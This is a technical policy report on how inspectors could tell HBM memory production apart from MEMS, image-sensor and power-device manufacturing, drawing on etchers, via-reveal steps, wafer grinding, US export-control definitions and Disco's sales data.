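Motion sensors and microphones are MEMS (microelectromechanical systems), devices with tiny moving parts carved from silicon. A motion sensor contains a weight on springs, and deep narrow trenches separate the moving silicon from the fixed silicon around it. A microphone needs a large cavity behind its membrane, so the etcher cuts through most or all of the wafer. In a camera chip, isolation trenches stop light and charge from leaking between neighbouring pixels. Capacitors with more surface store more charge, so silicon capacitors use trenches to fit a large surface into a small area.

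The etched features most similar to an HBM via are the interposer via and the deep trench in a high-voltage power transistor. Motion-sensor trenches also overlap with HBM vias in depth and aspect ratio. Image-sensor isolation trenches have a high aspect ratio but are only a few micrometres deep, so their makers need precision much more than speed and may well choose another type of etcher.

Most of these other features are long slots, and gas reaches the floor of a slot more easily than the floor of a round hole of the same width. An etcher that manages a depth-to-width ratio of 10 to 1 in a motion-sensor trench might therefore do worse in a via. A plant could probably still use the machine for HBM, with somewhat slower etching and more development time.

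The products differ more in how much silicon they expose to the plasma. An HBM4 die of 12.8 by 11 mm with 20,000 vias, each 5 µm wide, exposes about 0.4 square millimetres, or 0.3% of its area. A microphone with a cavity 0.6 mm across on a die of one square millimetre exposes 28%. Since exposed silicon uses up fluorine, a large exposed area slows the etch unless the machine supplies more gas and power. The microphone etcher also removes several hundred times as much silicon per wafer, which affects how much an analyst can learn from a plant's gas purchases.

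Etch rates differ for the same reasons. A modern machine can etch more than 20 µm a minute in wide, open features but may etch only a few micrometres a minute at the bottom of a narrow trench. A rate in a brochure means little without the width and depth of the hole and the exposed area.

Many MEMS wafers contain a buried layer of silicon oxide, and *Towards High Throughput Large Area Metalens Fabrication using UV-Nanoimprint lithography* notes that the Bosch process stops abruptly on such a layer. Trenches in faster-etching parts of the wafer reach the oxide first, but all the trenches end at the same depth. HBM vias end in solid silicon with no layer to stop the etch, so any difference in etch speed becomes a difference in depth. The memory maker therefore has to buy a machine that etches evenly, which matters less to a MEMS maker whose wafers have the oxide layer. Power trenches and silicon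 capacitors often end in solid silicon too, so their makers may need an equally even machine.

### The suppliers and their markets

The main suppliers sell to several of these industries. SPTS, a British company owned by the American equipment maker KLA, traces its deep etching business to silicon MEMS in the mid-1990s. SPTS's *Etch and Deposition Solutions for 2.5D/3D Packaging* offers the Rapier module for vias through wafers and interposers. The company also sells Rapier modules to MEMS makers.

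Lam Research, an American company, sells its Syndion etchers for vias and has added a version for power devices. Applied Materials has offered its Silvia etcher for vias. Tokyo Electron in Japan also makes silicon etchers. In China, NAURA and AMEC compete in deep silicon etching. AMEC markets its Primo TSV machine for packaging, image sensors and MEMS, so the "TSV" (through-silicon via) in a product's name doesn't establish that the buyer makes memory, or even vias.

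Chinese companies have competed in etching for years. The trade association SEMI argued that an earlier US export control on plasma etchers was ineffective because China already offered machines of comparable quality in large enough quantities (Federal Register, 2015). Export restrictions since then have given Chinese chipmakers more reason to buy domestic tools.

### The American definition of a via etcher

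The one official attempt to separate HBM-grade etchers from the rest is entry 3B001.c.4 on the US export control list, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The entry covers equipment "designed for" through-silicon via etch that meets three conditions:

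- a silicon etch rate above 7 µm a minute
- a variation in etch depth across the wafer of at most 2%
- a via aspect ratio of at least 10 to 1.

The exporter needs a licence to send such a machine to China, Macau or any other destination in a group of countries under US arms embargoes. The bureau chose an aspect ratio of 10 to 1 because it believes this describes the vias in advanced packaging and excludes those in older processes. It considers the speed and uniformity necessary for high-volume production.

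The aspect ratio distinguishes HBM vias from older image-sensor vias, but not from interposer vias. This hardly matters to an export-control agency that wants to restrict both HBM and interposers, but a verifier who has found a qualifying etcher still has to work out which of the two the plant makes.

HBM vias are also close to the 10 to 1 limit. A maker of 30 µm dies might need holes only about 40 µm deep, and if it kept them 5 µm wide, the ratio of depth to width would be 8 to 1. Its vias would take up more die area than a competitor's narrower ones, but it could make working HBM without ever etching at 10 to 1.

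Another weakness is that the entry sets an etch rate without specifying the width or depth of the test hole or the exposed area. In the first recipe that Jia and colleagues measured, the average depth etched per cycle fell by nearly a fifth between 10 and 70 cycles. If a machine that averaged 8 µm a minute in a shallow hole slowed by the same proportion in a deeper one, it could drop below 7 µm a minute. A seller and a regulator could therefore test the same etcher honestly and disagree about whether it meets the etch-rate condition.

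Uniformity is probably the most useful of the three conditions, because vias have no buried layer to stop the etch. But this condition is vague too, because the entry doesn't define how to calculate variation. Engineers often divide half the difference between the deepest and shallowest holes by the average depth. On that definition, 2% allows holes averaging 55 µm deep to differ by 2.2 µm. Using the full difference instead allows only 1.1 µm.

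Among MEMS and sensor etchers, some motion-sensor machines would probably meet all three conditions, at least on a favourable test, since their makers already work at high aspect ratios. A fast microphone etcher easily meets the speed condition on large cavities, and might meet the others with a different recipe. Etchers for deep power trenches and silicon capacitors are strong candidates because those structures need both depth and uniformity. Etchers for image-sensor isolation trenches are the least likely to qualify, since a trench 4 µm deep doesn't require an etch rate of 7 µm a minute. Counting the machines that would qualify requires test results for each one.

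The words "designed for" therefore exclude a machine that could cut HBM vias but that its maker designed only for MEMS, and they include a via etcher even if its buyer makes camera chips. Two other plasma-etcher entries in the same list, 3B001.c.1.a and 3B001.c.1.c, cover equipment "designed or modified" for its purpose, but 3B001.c.4 does not mention modification. An owner who converted a MEMS etcher to cut vias could argue that it was still outside the entry. The maker's intention is a reasonable criterion for a company filling in an export form, because the company can ask the maker, but it is almost useless to an inspector examining a ten-year-old machine that has had two owners.

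Entry 3B001.c.1.c of the same rule would be easier to inspect because it describes certain advanced etchers by their hardware: a pulsed power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately heated or cooled zones. An inspector could check much of that against a parts list, while checking 3B001.c.4 would mean running test wafers and cutting them open. But a manufacturer could avoid a hardware definition by redesigning the holder with nineteen zones.

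An etcher that meets neither definition would usually fall under 3B991, a much less strict entry for general chipmaking equipment. The bureau's note to that entry expressly includes machines for imaging devices. The same basic technology can therefore fall into a strict category or a loose one, depending on performance figures that come largely from the seller.

The entry may also have changed since December 2024, so it is worth checking the current wording before applying the definition. The bureau asked for comments on the entry and amended the wider rule in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

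Congress may make entry 3B001 more important. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) proposes that the government treat everything listed there on 1 January 2026 as equipment to withhold from China. Officials would review all licence applications under a presumption of denial, whereas the 2024 rule allows case-by-case review for some via etchers. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that congressional leaders moved three export-control measures into the annual defence bill in July 2026. This proposal appears to be one of them. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on 3 December. The final text was still pending a day later, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

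### How much HBM one etching chamber could support

The bureau set its speed limit with high-volume factories in mind. A verifier also has to consider small secret programmes, which by a rough calculation would need very little etching.

Suppose a via is 55 µm deep and the etcher averages exactly 7 µm a minute. The etch takes 7.9 minutes. Allow two minutes to change wafers and assume that the chamber is available 85% of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so

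43,200 × 0.85 ÷ (7.9 + 2) ≈ 3,700 wafers a month.

A large etcher may have several chambers, each etching its own wafer. A company that processed 100,000 wafers a month would need about 27 chambers at this rate. A purchase that large would be hard to explain for a sensor plant with small output.

The smaller of the two training projects in the first section uses 1,000 processors with eight HBM stacks each, or 8,000 stacks. A 12-layer stack has twelve dies with vias (eleven core dies and the base die), and a wafer holds roughly 400 dies, so the project would need about 240 etched wafers. One chamber could process them in two days, or in about eight if only a quarter of the stacks worked. Even the 80,000 stacks for 10,000 processors would take one chamber less than three weeks, not counting losses.

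A slower machine would still be enough for a state that wanted 240 wafers. At 3 µm a minute, well below the American limit, a chamber would process about 1,800 wafers a month, nearly half as many as a faster one. A commercial memory maker would reject such a machine because it would need twice as many of them.

These figures leave out the other hard parts of making HBM, including the DRAM itself, the copper filling, the thinning and the stacking. They also assume a working recipe, which could take a plant months to develop. Even so, they show that counting etchers has limited value for a verifier. A large fleet at a plant with no good use for it is suspicious, but a small hidden programme needs only one or two chambers, which are normal equipment at hundreds of legitimate sites. A sensor plant could lend a chamber to such a programme for a few days without buying anything.

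### What wafer size, recipes and masks reveal

Wafer size is the easiest thing to check and rules out the most machines. Modern DRAM is made on 300 mm wafers, while most MEMS plants use 150 or 200 mm wafers. A chamber built for 200 mm wafers cannot take a DRAM wafer. An evader could cut DRAM wafers down to 200 mm, but would lose more than half their area and would also need smaller machines for the later steps. A verifier could reasonably exclude most of these smaller etchers and concentrate on the 300 mm machines at interposer, image-sensor, power-device and capacitor plants. The model name may not show which wafer size a machine takes, because suppliers sell some product families in both sizes.

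Recipes are more informative about use. A recipe lists the gases, pressures, power levels, step times and number of cycles. A run of 90 short cycles is much more consistent with an HBM via than a run of several hours, which would suit a microphone cavity or a telescope part. But an HBM via and a deep power trench may use similar recipes, and a recipe's label is poor evidence of what it was used to etch. *Microfabrication techniques for trapped ion quantum information processing* (2010) describes how researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, used a recipe optimised for etches deeper than 200 µm to make one only 3 µm deep.

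A computer simulation can predict a hole's depth and wall angle from the etching recipe. Jia and colleagues fitted one to a few measured samples, then tested it on other holes. On their scale, an error of 1 means being wrong by 10% in depth and two degrees in angle. Their average errors were 0.34 for one recipe and 0.25 for the other. They had to fit the simulation separately for each recipe and know the width of the opening. An inspector would also need some sample wafers and the mask pattern, which a plant that was hiding something would be reluctant to provide.

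The recipe matters much less if the inspector can get the mask pattern. An HBM4 mask has thousands of identical round holes, each about 5 µm wide, crowded into a die of known size. A motion sensor's mask has combs and springs, a microphone's has one large opening, and a power transistor's has long parallel lines. Interposer vias are also round, but about twice as wide. Someone with an ordinary optical microscope could tell most of these patterns apart on a wafer waiting to enter the etcher.

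An inspector could tell HBM from nearly every MEMS product by the width and shape of the pattern's openings and the fraction of silicon they expose. The plant's owner could disclose those three facts without giving away the circuit, but would object to sharing the exact pattern as a trade secret, since it would reveal a good deal about the design. The three facts would describe only the wafers present on the day of the visit, and a plant with warning could remove its HBM wafers from the room in an hour. Run logs cover a longer period and are harder to falsify convincingly, because the number of runs has to agree with the plant's wafer records and stated output.

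## Exposing the vias from the back of the wafer

After grinding, the vias in an HBM wafer still end about 10 µm below its back surface. A plasma etcher then removes the silicon covering them, a step called the reveal etch. Many plants cut deep holes, but only a plant with vias buried in its wafers needs to uncover them, so a reveal etcher is better evidence of HBM production than the etcher that cut the vias. However, interposer makers also use reveal etchers, and a small secret programme could manage without one.

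### Why grinding stops above the copper

Grinding straight down to the vias would smear copper across the bare silicon. Copper that reached the transistors could make memory cells lose their charge sooner. Polishing down to the vias would also smear copper, according to Mumford, Hopkins and Guy in *A Dry Etch Approach To Reduce Roughness And Eliminate Visible Grind Marks*. Passive interposers have no transistors to contaminate. Frank Wei of Disco, a Japanese maker of grinders, told 3D InCites (2014) that a plant can grind such an interposer flat and expose all its vias at once, while memory dies need a layer of silicon left over the copper.

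Very thin wafers can also chip or crack during polishing. Mumford and colleagues say this becomes a danger at about 35 µm of remaining silicon. They propose smoothing the ground surface inside the reveal etcher instead. Two of the three work for SPTS, which sells etchers. Their process alternates between roughening the surface at random, which breaks up the grinding marks, and levelling it with ions. Twenty rounds take 320 seconds and remove about 2 µm. They report that a production line already uses the process in place of polishing.

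The 22 µm core dies calculated earlier for 16-layer HBM4 would be about 37 µm thick at the polishing stage, with about 15 µm still to etch away. HBM makers may therefore rely more on etchers and less on polishers for this step as stacks get taller.

### From buried vias to copper contacts

In the sequence Mumford and colleagues describe, the grinder thins the wafer to about 57 µm and the polisher takes it to 55 µm, which leaves 10 µm of silicon over the vias. The reveal etch then removes about 15 µm from the whole back surface. Removing the first 10 µm brings the silicon level with the via ends, and removing the other 5 µm leaves the tips standing 5 µm above it.

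The oxide liner keeps the copper covered throughout the etch. The main etching gas is again sulphur hexafluoride, and the etcher in their experiments can remove silicon about 100 times as fast as oxide. Lowering the silicon by 5 µm therefore removes only about 0.05 µm of the liner, a fifth of the liner thickness in Kumar's presentation. If the plasma breaks through the liner, the gas reacts with the copper, and more chips fail in later steps.

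The reveal etch needs no mask, and more than 99% of the surface is exposed silicon, according to SPTS (2022). The vias of an HBM4 die cover only about 0.3% of its area, so this step removes more than ninety times as much silicon as cutting the vias did. The etcher still removes 15 µm in less than two minutes at about 9 µm a minute, the rate in SPTS's *Via Reveal Processing* (2021).

The plant then deposits an insulating film on the back of the wafer at no more than about 175 °C, to protect the glue. The glue gives off gas in a vacuum, which can spoil the film, so the plant has to drive the gas out first. That takes a long time at such low temperatures. SPTS sells a module that does this for up to 75 wafers at once, and can build it into the same machine as the etching and deposition chambers. The final polish can safely expose the copper because the film protects the silicon.

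### An error budget in micrometres

A grinder makes the back of the wafer parallel to the grinder's table, so the silicon ends up too thin wherever the carrier or the glue is too thick. The vias also differ in depth, so some tips stand higher than others even after a uniform etch. Vartanian, Attota and colleagues (2013) explain in *TSV Reveal Metrology by the TSOM Method* that a tip that is too short makes no contact with the metal on the back, and one that is too tall may be damaged during polishing.

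The carrier alone can account for a good part of the variation. Chip Scale Review (2024) treats a total thickness variation (TTV, the difference between the thickest and thinnest points) below 1 µm across a 300 mm carrier as a demanding target. Dave Thomas of SPTS told 3D InCites in 2014 that, with the effects of carrier, glue and grinding combined, the thickness of the silicon on wafers entering production typically varied by 2.5 to 5 µm. Recipe tuning could usually reduce this to about 2 µm. Current HBM lines may well do better.

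Variation in via depth adds to this. *Process development and optimization for high-aspect ratio through-silicon via (TSV) etch* describes vias 55 µm deep, and the American limit for via etchers allows their depth to vary by 2%, or 1.1 µm.

Adding the errors directly gives the worst case, in which the thinnest silicon coincides with the deepest via. The other common method, the root sum of squares, √(a² + b²), gives a lower figure because independent errors rarely reach their extremes in the same place.

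| Wafer | Silicon thickness variation (µm) | Via depth variation (µm) | Direct sum (µm) | Root sum of squares (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven after grinding | 5.0 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Fairly even after grinding | 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Corrected during the etch | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Mumford and colleagues give a tip height of 1 to 5 µm, so heights can differ by at most 4 µm. Both calculations put the uneven wafer over this limit and the corrected one within it. The direct sum is safer here because grinding and etching errors often both vary from the centre of the wafer to its edge and can add together. The totals may be somewhat too high if Thomas's range already included differences in via depth.

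If the 2% limit is read more loosely, via depths could differ by 2.2 µm, which raises the direct sum for the corrected wafer to 4.2 µm, just over the limit. A plant whose via etcher produces less even depths therefore needs flatter wafers or a better reveal etcher.

Shorter tips save etching and polishing time but allow less variation in height. If the average tip is 1 µm high, a spread of more than 2 µm will leave some vias buried. Thomas said that SPTS had reached a silicon variation of 1.5 µm, but that was on exceptionally flat wafers from imec, a Belgian research centre.

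### Correcting the thickness and stopping in time

One remedy is to measure the wafer before grinding is finished. 3D InCites reports that Disco and the instrument maker Lasertec demonstrated this on an IBM wafer. An infrared instrument measured the silicon left above the vias, and the grinder tilted its table to even out the thickness. This also allows the grinder to stop closer to the copper without touching it.

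The reveal etcher can correct some of the remaining error. The machine that Mumford and colleagues used has two separately controlled plasma sources, each with its own gas flow. According to Silicon Semiconductor, the operator can make such a machine etch faster at the centre of the wafer or at the edge. This helps with ring-shaped errors, but it would do little for a wafer that is thicker on one side than the other.

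The etcher must also stop at the right moment, which differs from wafer to wafer. Endpoint detection systems identify that moment by monitoring the etch. SPTS's system, ReVia, detects the via tips as they emerge. According to SPTS's *Plasma Etch End-point Control*, it works even when vias cover less than 0.01% of the surface, about a thirtieth of the coverage on an HBM4 die. Without such a system, the operator has to measure the silicon above the vias on every wafer and adjust the etching time, according to Silicon Semiconductor.

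In *Process flexibility and unique end-point solution improve yields for post-TSV processing* (2012), SPTS called ReVia the industry's only endpoint system for via reveal. A patent by Miller, Sevillano and colleagues, *Methods for detecting endpoint for through-silicon via reveal applications*, covers another system, which uses a window in the chamber wall. A verifier who looked only for the ReVia name today could therefore miss machines from other suppliers.

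### The American definition of a reveal etcher

Entry 3B001.c.3 of the 2024 American export rule covers equipment designed for anisotropic dry etching, meaning plasma etching that works mainly in one direction. The machine must have all of the following:

- two or more independent radio-frequency sources, which power the plasma
- two or more independent gas sources
- a way to compensate for differences in wafer thickness after grinding
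- endpoint detection for via reveal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says these machines are used to package chips that have vias, such as HBM. They require a licence for the same destinations as via etchers. SPTS's Rapier XE, which Mumford and colleagues used in their experiments, appears to meet all four conditions when it has ReVia.

This definition is easier to check than the one for via etchers, because a parts list should show the power sources, the gas inlets and the endpoint system. Thickness compensation is harder to verify because it depends partly on software and recipes. The endpoint condition narrows the entry most, since two plasma sources are useful for many other kinds of etching.

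For the same reason, a buyer could avoid the entry by leaving out the endpoint system. A commercial HBM maker would lose time and wafers without it, but a small programme could manage. The 8,000 stacks in the earlier example require about 240 wafers with vias. Smoothing and revealing a wafer takes around ten minutes, so one chamber could process all of them in about 40 hours. Measuring each wafer individually would be tedious but feasible.

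The word "anisotropic" may leave another gap in the entry. Mumford and colleagues say their reveal process removes silicon isotropically, or equally in all directions, because the etcher only has to lower a flat surface. A machine designed only for isotropic etching might therefore do the job and fall outside the entry.

Wet etching and polishing can also expose the vias, as in the process that Peng, Ciou and colleagues (2015) describe, so a factory without a reveal etcher could still be making HBM.

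### Who else has vias to reveal

A plant can thin millions of wafers a year without ever needing to expose a buried via. The table compares the usual practice for each product, though individual designs differ.

| Product | Buried vias to reveal? | What the plant does at the back |
|---|---|---|
| HBM core and base dies | Yes, except in the top die | Reveal etch, insulation and polishing |
| Stacked DRAM for high-capacity server modules | Yes | Much the same as for HBM |
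| Silicon interposers | Yes | Reveal etch, or grinding to the copper |
| Processors with another die stacked on the back | Often | Reveal etch |
| Optical interposers | If the vias come before thinning | As for other interposers |
| Image sensors, including stacked ones | Usually not | Thinning, then vias from the back or direct bonding |
| Radio-frequency chips on silicon carbide | No | Etching from the back to the front metal |
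| Power devices | No | Thinning and a metal layer |
| Flash memory and ordinary DRAM | No | Thinning, then wires or bumps on the front |

Image sensors are the most important product that the reveal step helps rule out, because their makers thin so many wafers and usually make any vias last. Chip Scale Review (2023) lists the absence of a reveal step as an advantage of making vias last.

A sensor plant might still buy a similar etcher for plain thinning. In a project with imec, SPTS (2021) replaced some grinding and polishing with a plasma etch that removed 44 µm of silicon before via-last etching. The wafers ended up 5 µm thick, varying by about 1.2 µm. SPTS offers its ReVia endpoint method only for via reveal. For thinning, it recommends a method that measures the remaining silicon with infrared light, and it lists separate methods for MEMS, via-last holes and radio-frequency chips. An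 etcher with ReVia is therefore hard to explain at a plant that makes only sensors or power devices.

An etcher with via-reveal endpoint detection is probably the most specific single tool in the HBM sequence. But it indicates buried vias, and HBM is only one of the products that have them. Lau and colleagues compare several ways to make interposers, all of which involve etching the silicon and exposing the copper, even those that need no temporary carrier. In 2013, Chao and Lu of the Taiwanese packaging company Siliconware described a single reveal process for both finished chip wafers and interposers, so a packaging company with such an etcher could use it for either. Server memory is even harder to distinguish from HBM, because the same companies make both.

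*Fabrication of superconducting through-silicon vias* (2021) describes a simpler process for quantum-computer interposers, in which grinding and polishing a 200 mm wafer down to 200 µm exposes the vias. A verifier could rule out that production line as a source of AI memory by its wafer size alone.

Wafers are unusually easy to identify just after the reveal etch, because the via tips are exposed. HBM tips are about 5 µm wide and interposer tips about 10 µm. The two also differ in thickness, which Lau and colleagues give as 50 µm or less for memory chips with vias and 100 to 200 µm for interposers. Vartanian and colleagues measured the height and width of 5 µm tips with white-light interferometry, a fast optical method that doesn't damage the wafer. An inspector could use it without seeing the mask or the circuit on the other side.

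The via tips stay visible only until the plant insulates them. Mumford and colleagues say plants generally inspect the back of the wafer with a microscope before they cover the vias with metal pads. If a plant keeps images from this inspection, they could show an inspector what it was making months before the visit.

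## Grinding wafers thin: memory, image sensors and power devices compared

A grinder is much weaker evidence of HBM production than a reveal etcher, because nearly every chipmaker thins its wafers. Makers of phone camera sensors thin theirs to a few micrometres, and the thinnest power devices are now thinner than HBM dies. An inspector can still learn a good deal from how a plant supports the wafer during grinding, how thin it makes the silicon and where the wafer goes next.

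### How a grinder thins a wafer

Most of a finished wafer's 775 µm thickness only keeps it stiff while the plant builds circuits on its surface. Grinding removes the surplus near the end of production. Disco's *Tech Briefing 2023* (2023) calls grinding and dicing a "mid-process" because they belong to packaging but are still done on whole wafers. A mistake at this stage can ruin hundreds of finished dies.

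A saw first trims the rim of any wafer that will be ground very thin. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the cut must be at least as deep as the wafer's final thickness. An untrimmed edge may chip, and the resulting crack can run across the whole wafer.

The plant covers the front of the wafer with tape, or glues the wafer to a carrier if the back will need further processing. The wafer then lies face down on a rotating table that holds it by suction, while a spinning wheel presses on its back. The wheel carries blocks of abrasive grains, usually diamond, held in a softer bond. Pores in the blocks carry away the silicon dust. As the grains wear out, the bond releases them and exposes fresh ones.

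Disco's *Tech Briefing 2025* (2025) explains why thinning usually takes two wheels. A coarse wheel has large grains, so it cuts faster and wears more slowly than a fine wheel, but it does more damage to the silicon. The coarse wheel therefore removes most of the silicon and the fine wheel takes off the last few tens of micrometres. Many of Disco's machines have two spindles and three tables, so they can load one wafer while they grind two others.

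The machine measures the wafer as it grinds. A contact gauge rests one probe on the table and another on the wafer and measures the difference in height, which includes any tape, glue or carrier under the silicon. An infrared gauge measures only the silicon, using light reflected from both of its faces. If the glue under an HBM wafer is 2 µm thicker than under the previous one, a machine that relies on the contact gauge will leave the silicon 2 µm too thin and bring the wheel 2 µm closer to the copper vias.

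Even a fine grinding wheel removes silicon by breaking it, which leaves tiny cracks beneath the mirror-like surface, typically within the top micrometre or so. The cracks hardly matter in a thick wafer, but they may make a thin die snap when a machine picks it up, and the damaged layer can also bend the wafer. Makers therefore often remove this layer, a step called stress relief. Disco offers dry polishing (which it describes as widely adopted), wet polishing for cleaner surfaces, and fluorine plasma etching for stronger dies. Makers of ordinary memory sometimes leave a little damage on purpose, because it traps stray metal atoms before they reach the memory cells.

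An equipment maker quoted by Semiconductor Engineering puts the unevenness left on a wafer at several micrometres after grinding, several hundred nanometres after polishing, and 10 to 100 nanometres after plasma etching. These are best-case figures. Rick Reed of Amkor, the packaging company, told the same publication that its grinding adds about 2 µm of variation and that the carrier, adhesive and etch bring the total to about 5 µm, so at least half of the variation comes from outside the grinder.

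### Supporting rims, early cuts and lasers

Some ways of thinning and cutting wafers suit particular products so well that they count against HBM.

Power-device makers usually coat the back of the thinned wafer with metal, a process that can be too hot for ordinary grinding tape. Disco's Taiko process avoids both the tape and the carrier. A wheel smaller than the wafer grinds only the inner area and leaves an outer ring about 3 mm wide at nearly the original thickness. The ring keeps the wafer stiff enough to handle, and the plant cuts the ring off before dicing. Disco has sold Taiko grinders since 2008.

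The rim is a serious obstacle to making HBM. After the reveal etch, the plant has to polish the back of the wafer flat, and a raised rim would hold the polishing pad away from the surface. A Taiko grinder is therefore good evidence that a line makes power devices. It doesn't rule out HBM production elsewhere in the plant, where there may be ordinary grinders.

In dicing before grinding, a saw cuts grooves partway into the front of the full-thickness wafer, and a grinder then thins the back until it reaches the grooves and the dies separate on their tape. Disco's 2023 briefing recommends this method because it causes less chipping on the backs of the dies. But HBM dies with vias have to stay together in a wafer after grinding, while the plant exposes the vias and adds metal pads. An HBM maker could use the method only for the top die, which has no vias. Ordinary DRAM and flash memory don't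 have this restriction.

In stealth dicing, a laser focused beneath the surface of the silicon creates a weakened layer, and stretching the tape then splits the wafer along it. The process uses no water and makes little dust, so it suits motion sensors with delicate moving parts. Flash-memory makers can also run the laser before grinding, so that the pressure of the wheel separates the dies. An HBM maker could use the same laser after finishing the back of the wafer. The presence of the laser is therefore weak evidence of what a plant makes, but a record that it ran before the grinder would count against HBM.

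### Four kinds of thin wafer

The HBM figures in this table come from the sources in earlier sections and from Reed's estimate. The other figures are rough engineering ranges, and individual products may fall outside them.

| Product | Final silicon thickness (µm) | Wafer diameter (mm) | Thickness variation across the wafer (µm) | Support during grinding | Next main step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
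| HBM core dies | 30–50 | 300 | 2–5 before the reveal etch | Removable carrier | Reveal etch |
| Back-illuminated image sensors | 2–6 | Mostly 300 | Well below 1 after the final etch or polish | Second wafer, bonded permanently | Vias or contacts from the back, then colour filters |
| Silicon power devices | 40–120, with some at 20 | 200 or 300 | A few | Supporting rim, tape or carrier | Metal on the back |
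| Ordinary DRAM, flash and logic | 30–200, though some logic stays thicker | Mostly 300 | A few | Tape | Dicing |

In a back-illuminated image sensor, light enters through the back of the chip, so the maker has to remove almost all the silicon behind the pixels. It first bonds the sensor wafer face down to another wafer, which stays in the product and often carries the camera's processing circuits. Grinding does only the rough thinning, because if a 3 µm layer varied by 1 µm, some pixels would respond noticeably more strongly to red light than others. Makers finish with etching and polishing that can stop at a built-in layer.

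Many power devices are thinned to reduce electrical resistance, because current flows from the front of the chip to the back and the silicon in between wastes power as heat. In October 2024, the German chipmaker Infineon announced 300 mm power wafers only 20 µm thick, about half as thick as the thinnest then in common use. It named AI data centres among the customers for the resulting power supplies. But high-voltage devices need thick silicon to withstand the voltage, so a chip rated at 1,200 volts is usually still over 100 µm thick.

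Final wafer thickness distinguishes HBM from image sensors and high-voltage power devices, but not from flash memory or Infineon's thin power wafers. Before Infineon's wafers, an inspector could have treated a 300 mm wafer thinner than 40 µm as probable memory, though not necessarily HBM, because flash makers also stack eight or sixteen thin dies in a package. Now such a wafer could also be a power device.

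The support method is a better guide. Ordinary memory wafers go onto tape because only cutting remains. HBM wafers go onto a carrier because their backs still need much more processing. Power-device makers may also use a carrier, especially for very thin wafers, but the next step distinguishes the two because power devices get a continuous metal layer instead of a reveal etch.

### Why weighing the silicon doesn't help

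Grinding turns most of a wafer into dust, which leaves the machine in its cooling water. A verifier might hope to learn something from the quantity. The mass removed is

density × π × radius² × thickness removed.

Silicon has a density of 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre. Thinning a 300 mm wafer from 775 to 50 µm removes 0.0725 cm of it, so

2.33 × π × 15² × 0.0725 ≈ 119 grams.

The same calculation for other products gives nearly the same answer.

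| Wafer | Thickness before and after (µm) | Silicon removed (g) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 300 mm | 775 to 50 | 119 |
| HBM with thinner dies, 300 mm | 775 to 30 | 123 |
| Image sensor, 300 mm | 775 to 3 | 127 |
| Thinnest power device, 300 mm | 775 to 20 | 124 |
| Flash memory, 300 mm | 775 to 40 | 121 |
| Ordinary DRAM, 300 mm | 775 to 100 | 111 |
| Power device, 200 mm | 725 to 60 | 49 |

These totals include silicon that the plant polishes or etches away after grinding. A Taiko rim would reduce the mass by about 4%. Only the total for the smaller wafer differs much from the others, and an inspector can see that wafer's size without weighing the silicon.

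Thinning an image-sensor wafer to 3 µm removes about 8 grams, or 6%, more silicon than thinning an HBM wafer to 50 µm. A sensor plant that processed 6% fewer wafers than an HBM plant would remove the same total. The amount of silicon removed therefore shows roughly how many wafers a plant processed, but almost nothing about what it made.

Checking silicon waste against the declared wafer count could still expose a false declaration if the hidden production were large. A plant that reported 10,000 wafers a month, all thinned to 50 µm, should produce about 1.2 tonnes of silicon waste, so two tonnes would need an explanation. The small programme in the earlier sections needs only 240 wafers with vias, which would add 29 kilograms, or 2.4% of that plant's monthly total. Ordinary losses in filters and drains could easily mask a difference that small.

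The grinder would not limit such a programme either. At four minutes a wafer, one machine would grind 240 wafers in 16 hours. A flash-memory plant could fit that into a weekend if it had carriers and a way to bond the wafers to them.

### What Disco's sales reveal

Disco is by far the largest maker of wafer grinders. Commonly quoted estimates put its share of the market for grinding and dicing machines at 70% to 80%, although its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2026), mentions only a "high share". Sales in the year to March 2026 rose 11% to 436.9 billion yen. The company reported strong demand for HBM and advanced processors, and weak demand for power devices because electric-vehicle sales had slowed.

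The growth has continued since then. In July 2026, Disco forecast a net profit of 73.8 billion yen for the six months to September, citing demand from AI-chip production (Chiang, *Disco lifts first-half profit forecast on steady AI equipment demand*, 2026). It earned 80.4 billion yen (dpa-AFX, *Disco Corporation Bottom Line Climbs In H1*, 2026), about 44% more than a year earlier.

Disco's breakdown of grinder shipments by customer type is of limited use to a verifier because the integrated-circuit category combines HBM with ordinary memory and processors. In its *FY2025 Third Quarter Financial Results* (2026), makers of integrated circuits account for 68% of shipments between October and December 2025. Another 15% went to makers of other semiconductors (mainly power devices), 10% to companies that make blank wafers and 6% outside the semiconductor industry. The integrated-circuit share also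 varies widely between quarters, rising from 48% in early 2025 to 80% three months later.

Disco attributes the year's growth in grinders for integrated circuits mainly to generative AI, but that category includes much more than HBM. An AI chip package also contains processors and usually a silicon interposer, which both need thinning, and the packaging company grinds the moulding compound around the finished assembly. A jump in "AI" grinder sales could therefore come entirely from the processor side.

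The regional figures are even less helpful for locating HBM production. South Korea, home to the two largest HBM makers, accounted for only 6% of Disco's sales in that quarter, down from 14% in the spring of 2024. China accounted for 34%, although no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume. The Chinese figure includes sales to foreign companies' factories in China, and all the regional figures include saws and consumables.

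Sales records also lag deliveries, because Disco records the sale of a machine only after the customer has inspected and accepted it. They could therefore omit machines already delivered for a new HBM line. Disco (2026) tells investors that shipments are a better measure of customers' plans. Between April and June 2026, Disco shipped goods worth 135.9 billion yen but recorded sales of 114.3 billion yen, according to Quartr's *Disco (6146) Q1 2026 earnings summary*.

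Disco's engineering records probably contain better evidence. Customers can send the company samples for a free test cut before they buy. Disco says that small changes in a wheel's speed or feed greatly affect the result and that customers find it hard to work out the right settings themselves, so its engineers experiment on the customer's material and report back. A new HBM maker would have good reason to ask for this help, and a realistic sample would include the carrier, the glue and perhaps the buried vias.

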